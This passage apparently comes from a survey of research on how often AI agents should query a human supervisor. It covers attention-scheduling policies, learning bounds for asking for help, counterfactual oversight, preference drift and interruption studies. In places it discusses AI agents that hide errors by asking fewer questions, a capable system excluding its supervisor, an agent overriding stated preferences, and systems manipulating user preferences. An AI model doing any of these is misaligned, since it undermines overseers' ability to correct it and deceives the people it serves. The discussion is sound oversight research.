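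When several agents are waiting, a convenient approach is to score each one and help the agent with the highest score. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that can get stuck and then need a person to free them. The person can also steer a robot that isn't stuck, to make trouble less likely. Each robot's score is roughly the largest penalty that could be placed on helping it with the help still being worthwhile. The method calculates each score separately, so it stays fast when there are many robots.

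In simulations with up to four robots and two people, this rule stayed within 1.13 times the lowest possible cost. In larger simulations, it did better than the simpler rules, and helping only robots already stuck did worst. The method requires each robot's probabilities of success and failure, with and without help. It also assumes that once the people have chosen which robots to help, what happens to one robot doesn't affect the others.

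Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each task separately is always optimal in their model. Their example has three agents with no other work left and a supervisor who is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its answer is in the records. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the supervisor can answer its question. Searches, notifications and answers have very small costs.

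| Waiting tasks | Total cost if the supervisor answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the supervisor should answer A. The agent on task B will probably search without success, but making it wait does little harm. If C is added, the supervisor should answer B first, even though A and B are unchanged. The agent on task A can search in the meantime, and it will probably succeed, which leaves the supervisor free for C. If the supervisor answered A first, B and C would probably both still need an answer afterwards.

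Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues compared 3,942 random sets of three tasks. Adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of the sets and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A simple score may therefore work well in practice if it accounts for how likely an agent is to find the answer itself.

### A price for the supervisor's attention

Finding the best policy for many agents soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only small parts of the problem exactly. It calculates the cost of each task with its own supervisor, and the cost of each pair of tasks sharing one. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's price of attention.

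Suppose that two agents can only wait for answers, that their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and that the supervisor is available half the time. The supervisor should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the supervisor adds 2 to the pair's expected cost. The policy estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding up the cost of each task on its own and the added cost for every pair. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

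This policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no further search can succeed, so that every answer has to come from the supervisor, the policy is within a factor of two of the optimum. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a bound that can be checked case by case, but a full check takes about as much computation as finding the optimal policy.

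They tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. The table shows how far each policy's cost was above the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Average excess | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Never search, ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
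| Never search, ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

With so few tasks, most of the improvement comes simply from weighing searches against questions. The prices matter more when more agents compete for the supervisor, because a value-of-information calculation for one agent leaves out the delay its question causes the others, and this delay grows with the number of agents. In a separate set of simulations, using the prices saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

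Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks. The agents had to find the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit they had not been told. Each search returned six documents, such as drafts, outdated versions and suppliers' recommendations. If the search succeeded, one of them stated the real limit. A script played the supervisor. They ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings.

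The policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two others when the supervisor was always available and searches were expensive, where all three asked every question. The prices helped most when searches were expensive and the supervisor was available only a quarter of the time. There, adding the prices raised the number of searches per set from zero to 3.6, reduced the number of questions from four to three, and lowered the cost by 11.2% on average. Ten sets are too few to estimate the saving precisely, since it varied widely with when the supervisor was free, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

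The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 tasks and never mistook a failed search for a successful one. The case study therefore shows that the policy works when agents know whether they have found the answer, but it is a weak test of what happens when they don't, because a careful reader could identify the correct limit from the documents.

### What the model leaves out

The policy requires estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the supervisor is available. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong values for each. The average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst single case was 10.26% above the optimum and occurred when the estimate of the supervisor's availability was too low. With this error, the method without prices did better on average, because the policy held back questions that the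 supervisor had time to answer.

The model also assumes that the supervisor answers at most one question per period and that their availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next. Real supervisors often sit down, answer several questions in a row and leave again, so it would help to have all the questions ready when they arrive.

In the model, every answer is correct, and so is everything a successful search finds. The agents never act on a guess and fix the result later, although that often takes the least effort when work is easy to undo.

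No one reviews finished work either. Each agent knows exactly which piece of information it lacks, so it can't make the confident mistakes that full review is meant to catch. With real agents, review would take up some of the supervisor's attention that questions need. If an otherwise always available supervisor spent a random half of all periods reviewing, even an agent with no one ahead of it would wait an average of two periods for an answer instead of one.

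## Theory of learning: how far the number of questions can fall

### Two agents that ask four questions a day

The formulas for the time taken by asking and by full review treated the agent's error rate, query rate and coverage as fixed, but learning changes all three. In the example with the slower reviewer, the 200 daily decisions included ten would-be errors and 20 queries. Asking took 340 minutes in total, and full review took 520.

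Suppose that after some months the agent sends four queries and would get only two decisions wrong, while the other values stay the same. Asking now takes 68 minutes in total, 32 for the queries and 36 for missed errors. Full review falls only to 424 minutes, because 400 of them are reading time. Full review would be better only if a missed error lost more than 1,840 minutes, or about 31 hours.

Another agent might also ask four questions a day, but only because it has become more confident. It would still get ten decisions wrong. Even if all four questions concern real errors, six others get through and the total is 392 minutes, which is more than when it asked 20 questions. The supervisor receives four questions a day from either agent, so they can't tell the two apart without checking some of the work the agents didn't ask about.

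Asking fewer questions is therefore an improvement only if errors stay rare. Several researchers have tried to prove when an agent can achieve both, and most focus on errors that nobody can repair.

### Learning when mistakes are irreparable

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions in a row. For each one, the agent either acts on its own or asks the supervisor (the "mentor") and does what the supervisor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so tiny risks add up. If each decision is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through a day of 200 decisions is 98%, but the chance of getting through 250 such days is below 1%.

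The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the supervisor's answers. Its regret is the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T decisions minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks questions on a shrinking share of decisions.

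An agent can ask less over time only if it can learn something about other situations from an answer about one. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If the supervisor told the agent to delete a test table unused for 90 days, deleting one unused for 91 days should be almost as safe. More precisely, reusing an answer in a new situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

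Even with this assumption, the aim cannot be achieved in general. Plaut and colleagues show that for any agent that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions, there are cases in which the supervisor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%.

In these cases, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and there are two possible actions. The range consists of many equal sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. In a section it has never asked about, the agent can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. No single wrong guess is very dangerous, because similar situations must carry similar risks. The risk from a wrong guess is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, where the safe action may switch.

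The construction needs far more sections than questions, because otherwise the agent could ask about each section. But it needs far fewer sections than decisions, because narrow sections make wrong guesses almost harmless. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, asks 1,000 questions and faces 10,000 sections, and the constant in the assumption is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent then makes about 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of one in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

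### What makes success possible

The construction works because the supervisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. An agent can succeed if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the supervisor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete any table unused for more than x days" have a VC dimension of 1. For any one table, some such rule deletes it and another keeps it, but no such rule deletes a table unused for 30 days while keeping one unused for 60. In the impossible cases, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

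If the VC dimension is finite, the agent can succeed as long as the situations it meets don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

The algorithm asks some questions at random and uses the answers to shift weight toward the policies that would have predicted them. For the other decisions, it picks a policy according to these weights. If the supervisor has never chosen the action that policy proposes in a sufficiently similar situation, the algorithm asks.

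The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity test keeps the risk from each one small. The proof combines the two to limit the total risk. It also shows that the similarity test can't keep producing questions at the same rate forever, because a limited range can hold only a limited number of situations that are far apart. Counting these questions is still difficult because, after the supervisor rejects a proposed action, the agent may propose it again in a nearly identical situation and have to ask again.

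If n numbers describe a situation and the agent makes T decisions, the regret is at most of the order of T^(−1/(2n + 1)) log T, and the number of questions is at most of the order of T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) log T. The total risk shrinks as the number of decisions grows because an agent with more decisions ahead of it applies a stricter similarity test from the start.

The agent is guaranteed only to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the supervisor would have, so the guarantee is weak if the supervisor is unreliable. Plaut and colleagues think that if nobody can supervise an application with almost no risk, it may be better not to build it.

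### Doing the job well, too

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) added the goal of earning a high reward. In their setting, an action can permanently change which situations come next.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which or try both. Many earlier results avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it acts in the situations it reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as doing as well as possible, because nothing it does there changes its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a supervisor who starts from the same place and makes their own choices.

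They prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also does nearly as well as the supervisor in this new sense, without any change. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into a part from reaching worse situations than the supervisor would have reached and a part from choosing worse actions there. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the corresponding regret in the catastrophe model. Because that regret shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per decision approaches zero.

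In the new version, the shortfall and the number of questions both grow at most as fast as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), apart from a logarithm in the shortfall. This is slower than T, but often only slightly. The table shows the factor by which the number of decisions must grow to halve the bound on the query rate, ignoring logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
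|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 4 million times | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 4 trillion times | 4 million times |

Describing a coding agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers, so these bounds guarantee almost nothing for such an agent. They are worst-case limits, and a real agent may do much better. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggest that a stock of earlier examples could improve them considerably, because the agent would no longer have to explore every kind of situation by asking questions.

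The agent also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do. For example, two X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters probably indicate a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, that advice would not carry over, and an agent that compared only sizes would fail to ask the supervisor.

### Agents that start with a list of possibilities

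An agent can ask far less if it starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the supervisor behaves. The world may contain traps, situations that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Kosoy also assumes that the supervisor never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of choosing the best action.

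At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely each one now seems, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the supervisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the supervisor act and learns from what they do. It drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

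The bound on how many times the agent has to hand over to its supervisor grows with the fourth root of its planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound only tenfold. But the bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so a long list of hypotheses can mean many more handovers. The agent can become better than its supervisor, because it learns from the supervisor which actions are safe and works out for itself which of them are best.

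*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows an infinite list of models, as long as the entries can be numbered. The list could contain every computer program that might describe the supervisor's behavior. The paper's agent only tries to imitate the supervisor. It keeps the most probable models and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the agent asks the supervisor with the remaining probability.

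Suppose there are two leading models. One predicts that the supervisor would rename a file with probability 70% and leave it alone with probability 30%, and the other predicts 50% for each. The agent then renames the file with probability 50%, leaves it alone with probability 30%, and asks the supervisor with probability 20%. If the models agreed exactly, the agent would never ask, however random the supervisor's choices were, because it asks only when it is uncertain about the supervisor's probabilities.

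Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million possible models of the human recommender. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked 487 times on average, and no client left. However, on most steps no client wanted anything.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the result. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of the agent's query probabilities has a finite expected value, so the expected number of questions over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). But if all the models in the travel example start out equally likely, the proven limit on that expected value is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The proof therefore shows that questions must eventually become rare,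 but gives no useful estimate of when.

They also prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the supervisor in charge, it stays unlikely with the agent in charge. This protects against disasters nobody thought to describe in advance, although the protection weakens as the period gets longer. The table compares the three approaches. For Kosoy, T is the planning horizon.

| | What the agent knows at the start | What the supervisor must be like | Questions grow at most like | What the agent achieves |
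|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A simple class of policies, and which situations are similar | Their policy belongs to the class | T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)) | Nearly as much as the supervisor |
| Kosoy | A finite list that includes the truth | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | T^(1/4) | Nearly the best possible |
| Cohen and colleagues | A list that includes the supervisor's policy | Any policy on the list | T^(2/3) | Unlikely disasters stay unlikely |

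The approaches with lists need fewer questions because they assume that the supervisor's true policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many settings no model on the list will match the supervisor exactly. If the true policy is missing, the leading models may all make the same wrong prediction, and then the agent won't ask.

Even without catastrophes, the number of questions depends on how favorable the conditions are. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) considers a forecaster that follows the best of several prediction rules and can ask for the correct answer. The paper shows that if one rule is clearly better on average, the number of answers the forecaster needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of predictions, so a million predictions might take a few thousand answers. In the worst case, the number of answers grows in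 proportion to the number of predictions, and the forecaster can do no better than deciding at random when to ask.

### Learning only when to trust itself

An agent can also learn how often its answers are right without changing them. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a language model that gives each answer a confidence level, based for example on how many of its attempts at the same problem agree. It can return the answer or pass the problem to a queue of human experts. Its accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first.

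The best policy is to pass a problem to the experts if the language model's accuracy at that problem's level is below a threshold, which depends on the length of the queue and the time left. Learning removes only the questions that weren't worth asking, so questions needn't become rare in this setting. If the language model is right only half the time at some level, the system may keep passing those problems to the experts forever.

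The system finds out whether an answer was right only if it asks. Suppose its first three answers at some level happen to be correct. If it takes this as proof of high accuracy and stops asking, it may never discover that a third of its answers at that level are wrong.

Saketos and colleagues prevent this by having the system act on a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy. By their formula, a system meant to handle 50,000 problems needs 126 correct answers in a row at one level before it treats its accuracy there as at least 90%. For five million problems, it needs only 173. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, the total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of problems, and no method can do fundamentally better.

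### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to reduce the number of questions much further. Whenever a system would need its supervisor's judgment, it has a tiny chance, such as 0.001%, of consulting the supervisor, who may take a long time to respond. Either way, the system predicts what the supervisor would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Christiano calls this having a human in the counterfactual loop.

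At 0.001%, a million decisions lead to ten questions on average. A developer with one agent that makes 200 decisions a day would get a question about once every 500 working days. Someone supervising 5,000 such agents would get ten questions a day and could consider each carefully.

Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability of consulting the supervisor to zero. The first is to keep the supervisor in practice, since somebody who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. This requirement is weak, because one person can stay in practice by serving thousands of machines. The second is that the system needs examples to learn from. A capable system needs few, because it can draw on other things it knows about people. For example, somebody who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need to see the speaker's reaction to a dropped box. A weak system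 may have to consult its supervisor regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

Random selection has an advantage over asking when in doubt because it also covers cases where the system is confident and wrong. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that if the learner can't predict which cases the evaluator will rate, the rated cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. A system that does well on them should therefore do well in general. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses random questions for a similar purpose, but combines them with a test for unfamiliar situations.

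Like any very small spot check, random consultation prevents hardly any errors by itself, so almost all the protection comes from the quality of the predictions. Measuring that quality takes a long time. If the system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, the supervisor needs about 3,000 consultations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At ten consultations per million decisions, that takes 300 million decisions. A disastrous error that occurs once in a million decisions would probably happen long before it appeared among the consultations.

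Christiano concedes that the system may predict the supervisor's judgment wrongly, and that a correct prediction reproduces any mistake the supervisor would have made. The predictor also adds a part that can fail. Like every other form of oversight, the arrangement works only if the system cooperates. A capable system that wanted to exclude its supervisor would have many opportunities, so its designers must either prevent it from doing so or ensure that it has no reason to try.

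### When the supervisor is wrong

The theories make different assumptions about how wrong the human's answers can be. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, while Kosoy assumes that the supervisor may choose badly but never disastrously. Plaut and colleagues allow any mistake, but their agent then learns to make it too.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that standard methods for handing decisions to experts use the expert's answer unchanged, and studies systems that learn to correct it. Correcting answers makes sense for estimates. If a developer always expects a task to take half as long as it does, an agent can learn to double the figure. It makes much less sense for preferences, because the supervisor's answer is often the only standard of what is right. An agent that "corrects" a developer's choice of how to handle coupons may be ignoring an instruction.

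### When the right answer changes

The theories handle distribution shift far better when the agent meets new situations than when the situations stay the same and the right answers change. Plaut and colleagues' similarity test should detect a new situation and lead to a question. But if the developer decides that customers may no longer combine coupons with loyalty discounts, every order looks just as it did before. The agent has answers from nearly identical cases, so the test detects nothing unfamiliar.

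Better monitoring of the situations can't solve this. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, anything a monitor calculates from the inputs alone stays the same when the inputs do. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise concludes that without correct answers, a monitor can detect a change only if it affects the inputs. The agent can discover the new rule only if somebody tells it or corrects its work, or if it asks about a case it thought it understood.

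The agent can detect such a change by asking about random decisions, but only if it keeps asking. If it asks about 1% of decisions, it will make about 100 wrong decisions on average after a change before it asks about an affected one. At 10%, it will make about ten, and at Christiano's 0.001%, about 100,000.

The best rate depends on how often preferences change. Let M be the average number of decisions between changes, k the cost of a query and L the loss from each wrong decision. If the agent asks at random at a rate q, then between two changes it spends qkM on questions and loses about L/q to wrong decisions. The sum is smallest when

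q = √(L / (kM)).

If each question takes eight minutes, each error loses 60 minutes and preferences change every 50 working days, the best rate of random questions is about 2.7%, or five to six a day. Those questions and the errors made before the agent discovers each change take about 88 minutes a day. Adding the 68 minutes from the start of this section gives 156, far below the 424 for full review. The best rate halves if preferences change a quarter as often, and falls to zero only if they never change.

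*PEARL* (2026), which studies systems that learn users' preferences, proves the related result that no fixed rate of exploration is best both when preferences are stable and when some of them change. It also shows that if some users reverse their preferences, the total loss of a system that has stopped learning grows in proportion to the time since the change, while a system that adapts can limit the loss to a fixed amount per change. The proposed method becomes uncertain again only about the preferences that seem to have changed, so it doesn't have to relearn the rest. But an agent needs feedback before it can tell which preferences have changed.

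Gradual change has a similar effect. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) considers a rule that may change a little at every step. The learner needs enough past answers to learn from, but the older ones may be out of date. If the drift continues at a constant speed, the best compromise leaves a constant error rate. For one family of simple rules, the paper gives an algorithm whose limits on mistakes and questions both grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The share of questions depends roughly on the square root of the speed of drift, so drift that is four times slower allows about half as many questions. The paper also shows, for a basic version of this family, that a learner can guarantee an ever smaller share of mistakes only if the drift slows toward zero.

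Cohen and colleagues' theory is an exception, because it allows the supervisor's policy to depend on the whole history and change over time. But some model on the agent's list has to describe the change. A list of all simple programs would include a model of a developer who switches time zones on day 300, another for day 301, and so on for every other day. To be ready for a switch on any day, the agent must take many unlikely models seriously, and each extra model can add disagreement and therefore questions.

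Recent work on preference learning often still doesn't account for changing preferences. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) analyzes systems that ask users about their priorities. It assumes that these priorities never change and lists this as a limitation.

### When the agent changes the supervisor

All these results compare the agent with a standard that it can't affect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when it can. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Another question wouldn't help the assistant decide which request counts, because it already knows exactly what Alice wanted at both times.

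In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him from someone who never wants to see such material into someone who always does. No policy is best under both sets of preferences. A system that tries to satisfy Bob's current preferences at each moment will convert him, because one early loss leads to many later gains. Sticking to his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would never show him anything else.

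Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded the system for influencing people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that it would often do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

A falling query rate is harder to interpret when the supervisor's preferences can change. The agent may be asking less because it has learned what its supervisor wants, or because the supervisor's preferences have shifted toward what the agent usually does. A developer who has accepted the agent's style for a year may no longer object to things they would once have corrected. The agent's predictions are then accurate and it has little reason to ask, but its accuracy doesn't show that it learned the developer's original preferences.

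## Experiments on what an interruption costs

The benefit of having an agent ask fewer questions depends on how much each question burdens its supervisor. The time spent answering is easy to measure, but the disruption caused by the interruption is much harder to measure.

### Losing one's place

Even an interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. For U, they decided whether a character was underlined or in italics; for R, whether one was red or yellow; and so on. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box before they could continue.

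| | Four characters to type | Two letters to type |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wrong step just after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step at other times | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Delay in the next step | 0.3 seconds | No clear delay |

The effect lasted only one step. The students still judged colors and letters as accurately as before, so they had probably forgotten which step they were on rather than become careless in general. The longer interruptions led to about one extra mistake in 25, and the shorter ones to about one in 43. The researchers designed the task to produce such mistakes, so these rates don't carry over to programming. But a developer who answers a question halfway through a list of deployment commands also risks repeating or skipping one.

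*Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, summarizes a common explanation, the memory-for-goals theory. Under this theory, a suspended goal fades while the person attends to something else, and they have to bring it back to mind using cues around them. Altmann and colleagues argue that fading alone can't explain their results, because the shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step. They think that attention to one step normally keeps related steps ready in memory, and that turning to anything else stops this.

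The length of a question is therefore a poor measure of how much it disrupts a supervisor's work. Interruptions that were more than a third shorter still doubled the usual rate of wrong steps. A supervisor has to stop other work to answer yes or no, just as they would to write a paragraph.

### More speed and more stress

It is less clear that interruptions slow people down overall. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, an experimenter playing their boss phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The boss asked about personnel in one set, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

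| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails themselves | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People spent less time on the emails and wrote slightly shorter ones when the boss kept interrupting. Mark and colleagues suggest that they hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. People may still have restarted slowly after each interruption and made up the delay by working faster in between. The added stress appeared after only about 20 minutes, and the researchers couldn't say whether, over a whole day, people would get used to the interruptions or find them harder to bear.

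Related questions saved no time compared with unrelated ones, so the result gives little support to the idea that they are less disruptive. But they were only loosely related to the task. Knowing how many colleagues are at work doesn't help anyone answer an email about internships, whereas an agent may ask about the code the developer is editing.

Interruptions don't always make decisions worse either. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, participants seemed to remember only part of what they had learned before the interruption, but their choices were no worse overall.

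### Where the 23 minutes come from

The often-repeated figure of 23 minutes to regain focus after an interruption comes from an interview Gloria Mark gave to Gallup, not from the email experiment. She was discussing an earlier study in which researchers shadowed 36 office workers for three days. When workers resumed an interrupted task on the same day, they did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, and they had usually worked on about two other tasks in the meantime.

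The number therefore measures how long a task went untouched, not how long a person took to regain concentration. The News & Advance, which dates the interview to 2006, mentions the tasks in between but still calls the number a "recovery figure" and presents it as the time lost to each switch.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded similar delays on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. After leaving their work for an email or chat alert, people took an average of 8 to 9.5 minutes to go back to any program they had been using, and another 11 to 16.5 minutes to resume the work. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using. The averages must exclude these cases, because they alone would bring the average above 32 minutes.

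These are also elapsed times, and people may have spent much of them on other useful work. But the study shows that a short message can lead to a long absence. During the diversions, people opened emails about seven times as often as they had before the alert. An agent that emails its question therefore sends the supervisor to an inbox full of other things to do. The employees also returned sooner to windows that were mostly visible than to those covered by other windows, which fits the theory that cues help people resume.

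### Programmers returning to code

A common estimate, given in Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, is that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code after resuming work from an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber published an early version of the underlying analysis in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*. They measured the time from the start of each session to the first edit in about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. Programmers began editing within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

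However, the breaks between sessions lasted at least 15 minutes and could last all night. The recordings also didn't show whether a programmer was trying to remember old work or thinking about something new. Parnin and Rugaber therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on the time needed to resume a task. The figures are even less useful for estimating how long a developer needs to resume work after looking away for two minutes to answer a question.

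The more detailed records, from 12 of the programmers, show how much depends on where the work continues.

| Time to the first edit | Continued in the same block of code | Looked at other code first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |

Programmers made their first edit in the block they had last worked on in only 17% of sessions. They typically visited several other places in the code before changing anything, perhaps because the last edit wasn't enough to show them what they had planned to do next.

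Better cues may shorten this search. DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that the programmers relied heavily on notes. Even the position of the mouse pointer can help. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which people took longer to resume when the pointer was no longer on the button they had last clicked. *Souffleur* cites evidence that people resume faster if they are warned and rehearse their goal before the interruption. An agent could therefore announce a question a few seconds ahead and show it beside the developer's code instead of on top of it.

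### Choosing the moment

People should find it easier to stop when they have just finished part of a task, because they have less to remember. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment in which people's pupils, which widen under mental effort, returned to normal size right after they completed a subtask. Iqbal and Horvitz cite another in which people took longer to resume, and reacted more negatively, when they were interrupted during high mental workload.

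In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real programming. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered advice on code quality at three moments. The researchers logged 229 offers.

| Moment | Offers | Developer opened the advice | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After committing finished changes to the project's history | 155 | 52% | – |
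| After giving the AI an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After rejecting an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The developers were most receptive when they had just finished something, but the kinds of offer differed in content as well as timing. Somebody who has just rejected an AI's edit may not want more of its advice, whenever it is offered.

*Need Help?* (2024) tested programming assistants with 65 students. One version waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and a persistent version waited five. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), preference was 90% for the first version and 47% for the persistent one. Here too, the difference can't be attributed to timing alone, because the persistent version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and lacked some of the instructions that guided the other version's suggestions.

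Letting people decide when to respond may help less than expected. In Iqbal and Horvitz's recordings, people who switched to their email within 15 seconds of an alert took 16.5 minutes to resume their work after the diversion, and those who switched later took just under 16. For chat messages, the figures were 11 and 12 minutes. Neither difference was significant. However, people chose when to switch, so this wasn't an experiment, and some of the later switches were probably routine inbox checks.

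None of these studies compared questions asked one at a time with questions asked in a batch. According to the memory theory, batches should save time because the supervisor has to return to other work only once. If each answer takes one minute and each return takes four, five separate questions take 25 minutes and a batch of five takes nine. The saving is smaller if the questions concern five different tasks, because the supervisor then has to recall each one. While the questions for a batch accumulate, the agent has to wait, find other work or guess.

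Software can also try to estimate whether a person is interruptible. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions when a programmer types quickly, makes many corrections or faces many errors. The assistant in *Need Help?* instead offers help as soon as a program fails. Both choices are reasonable because a programmer can do without suggestions, but an agent that withholds a query may be unable to continue safely.

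### Assistants that speak up unprompted

In experiments with AI assistants, the messages are more like an agent's queries because they concern the work in progress. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs with three versions of an assistant. One version replied only when asked. The other two also stepped in on their own, such as when a student stopped typing or pasted in several lines of code.

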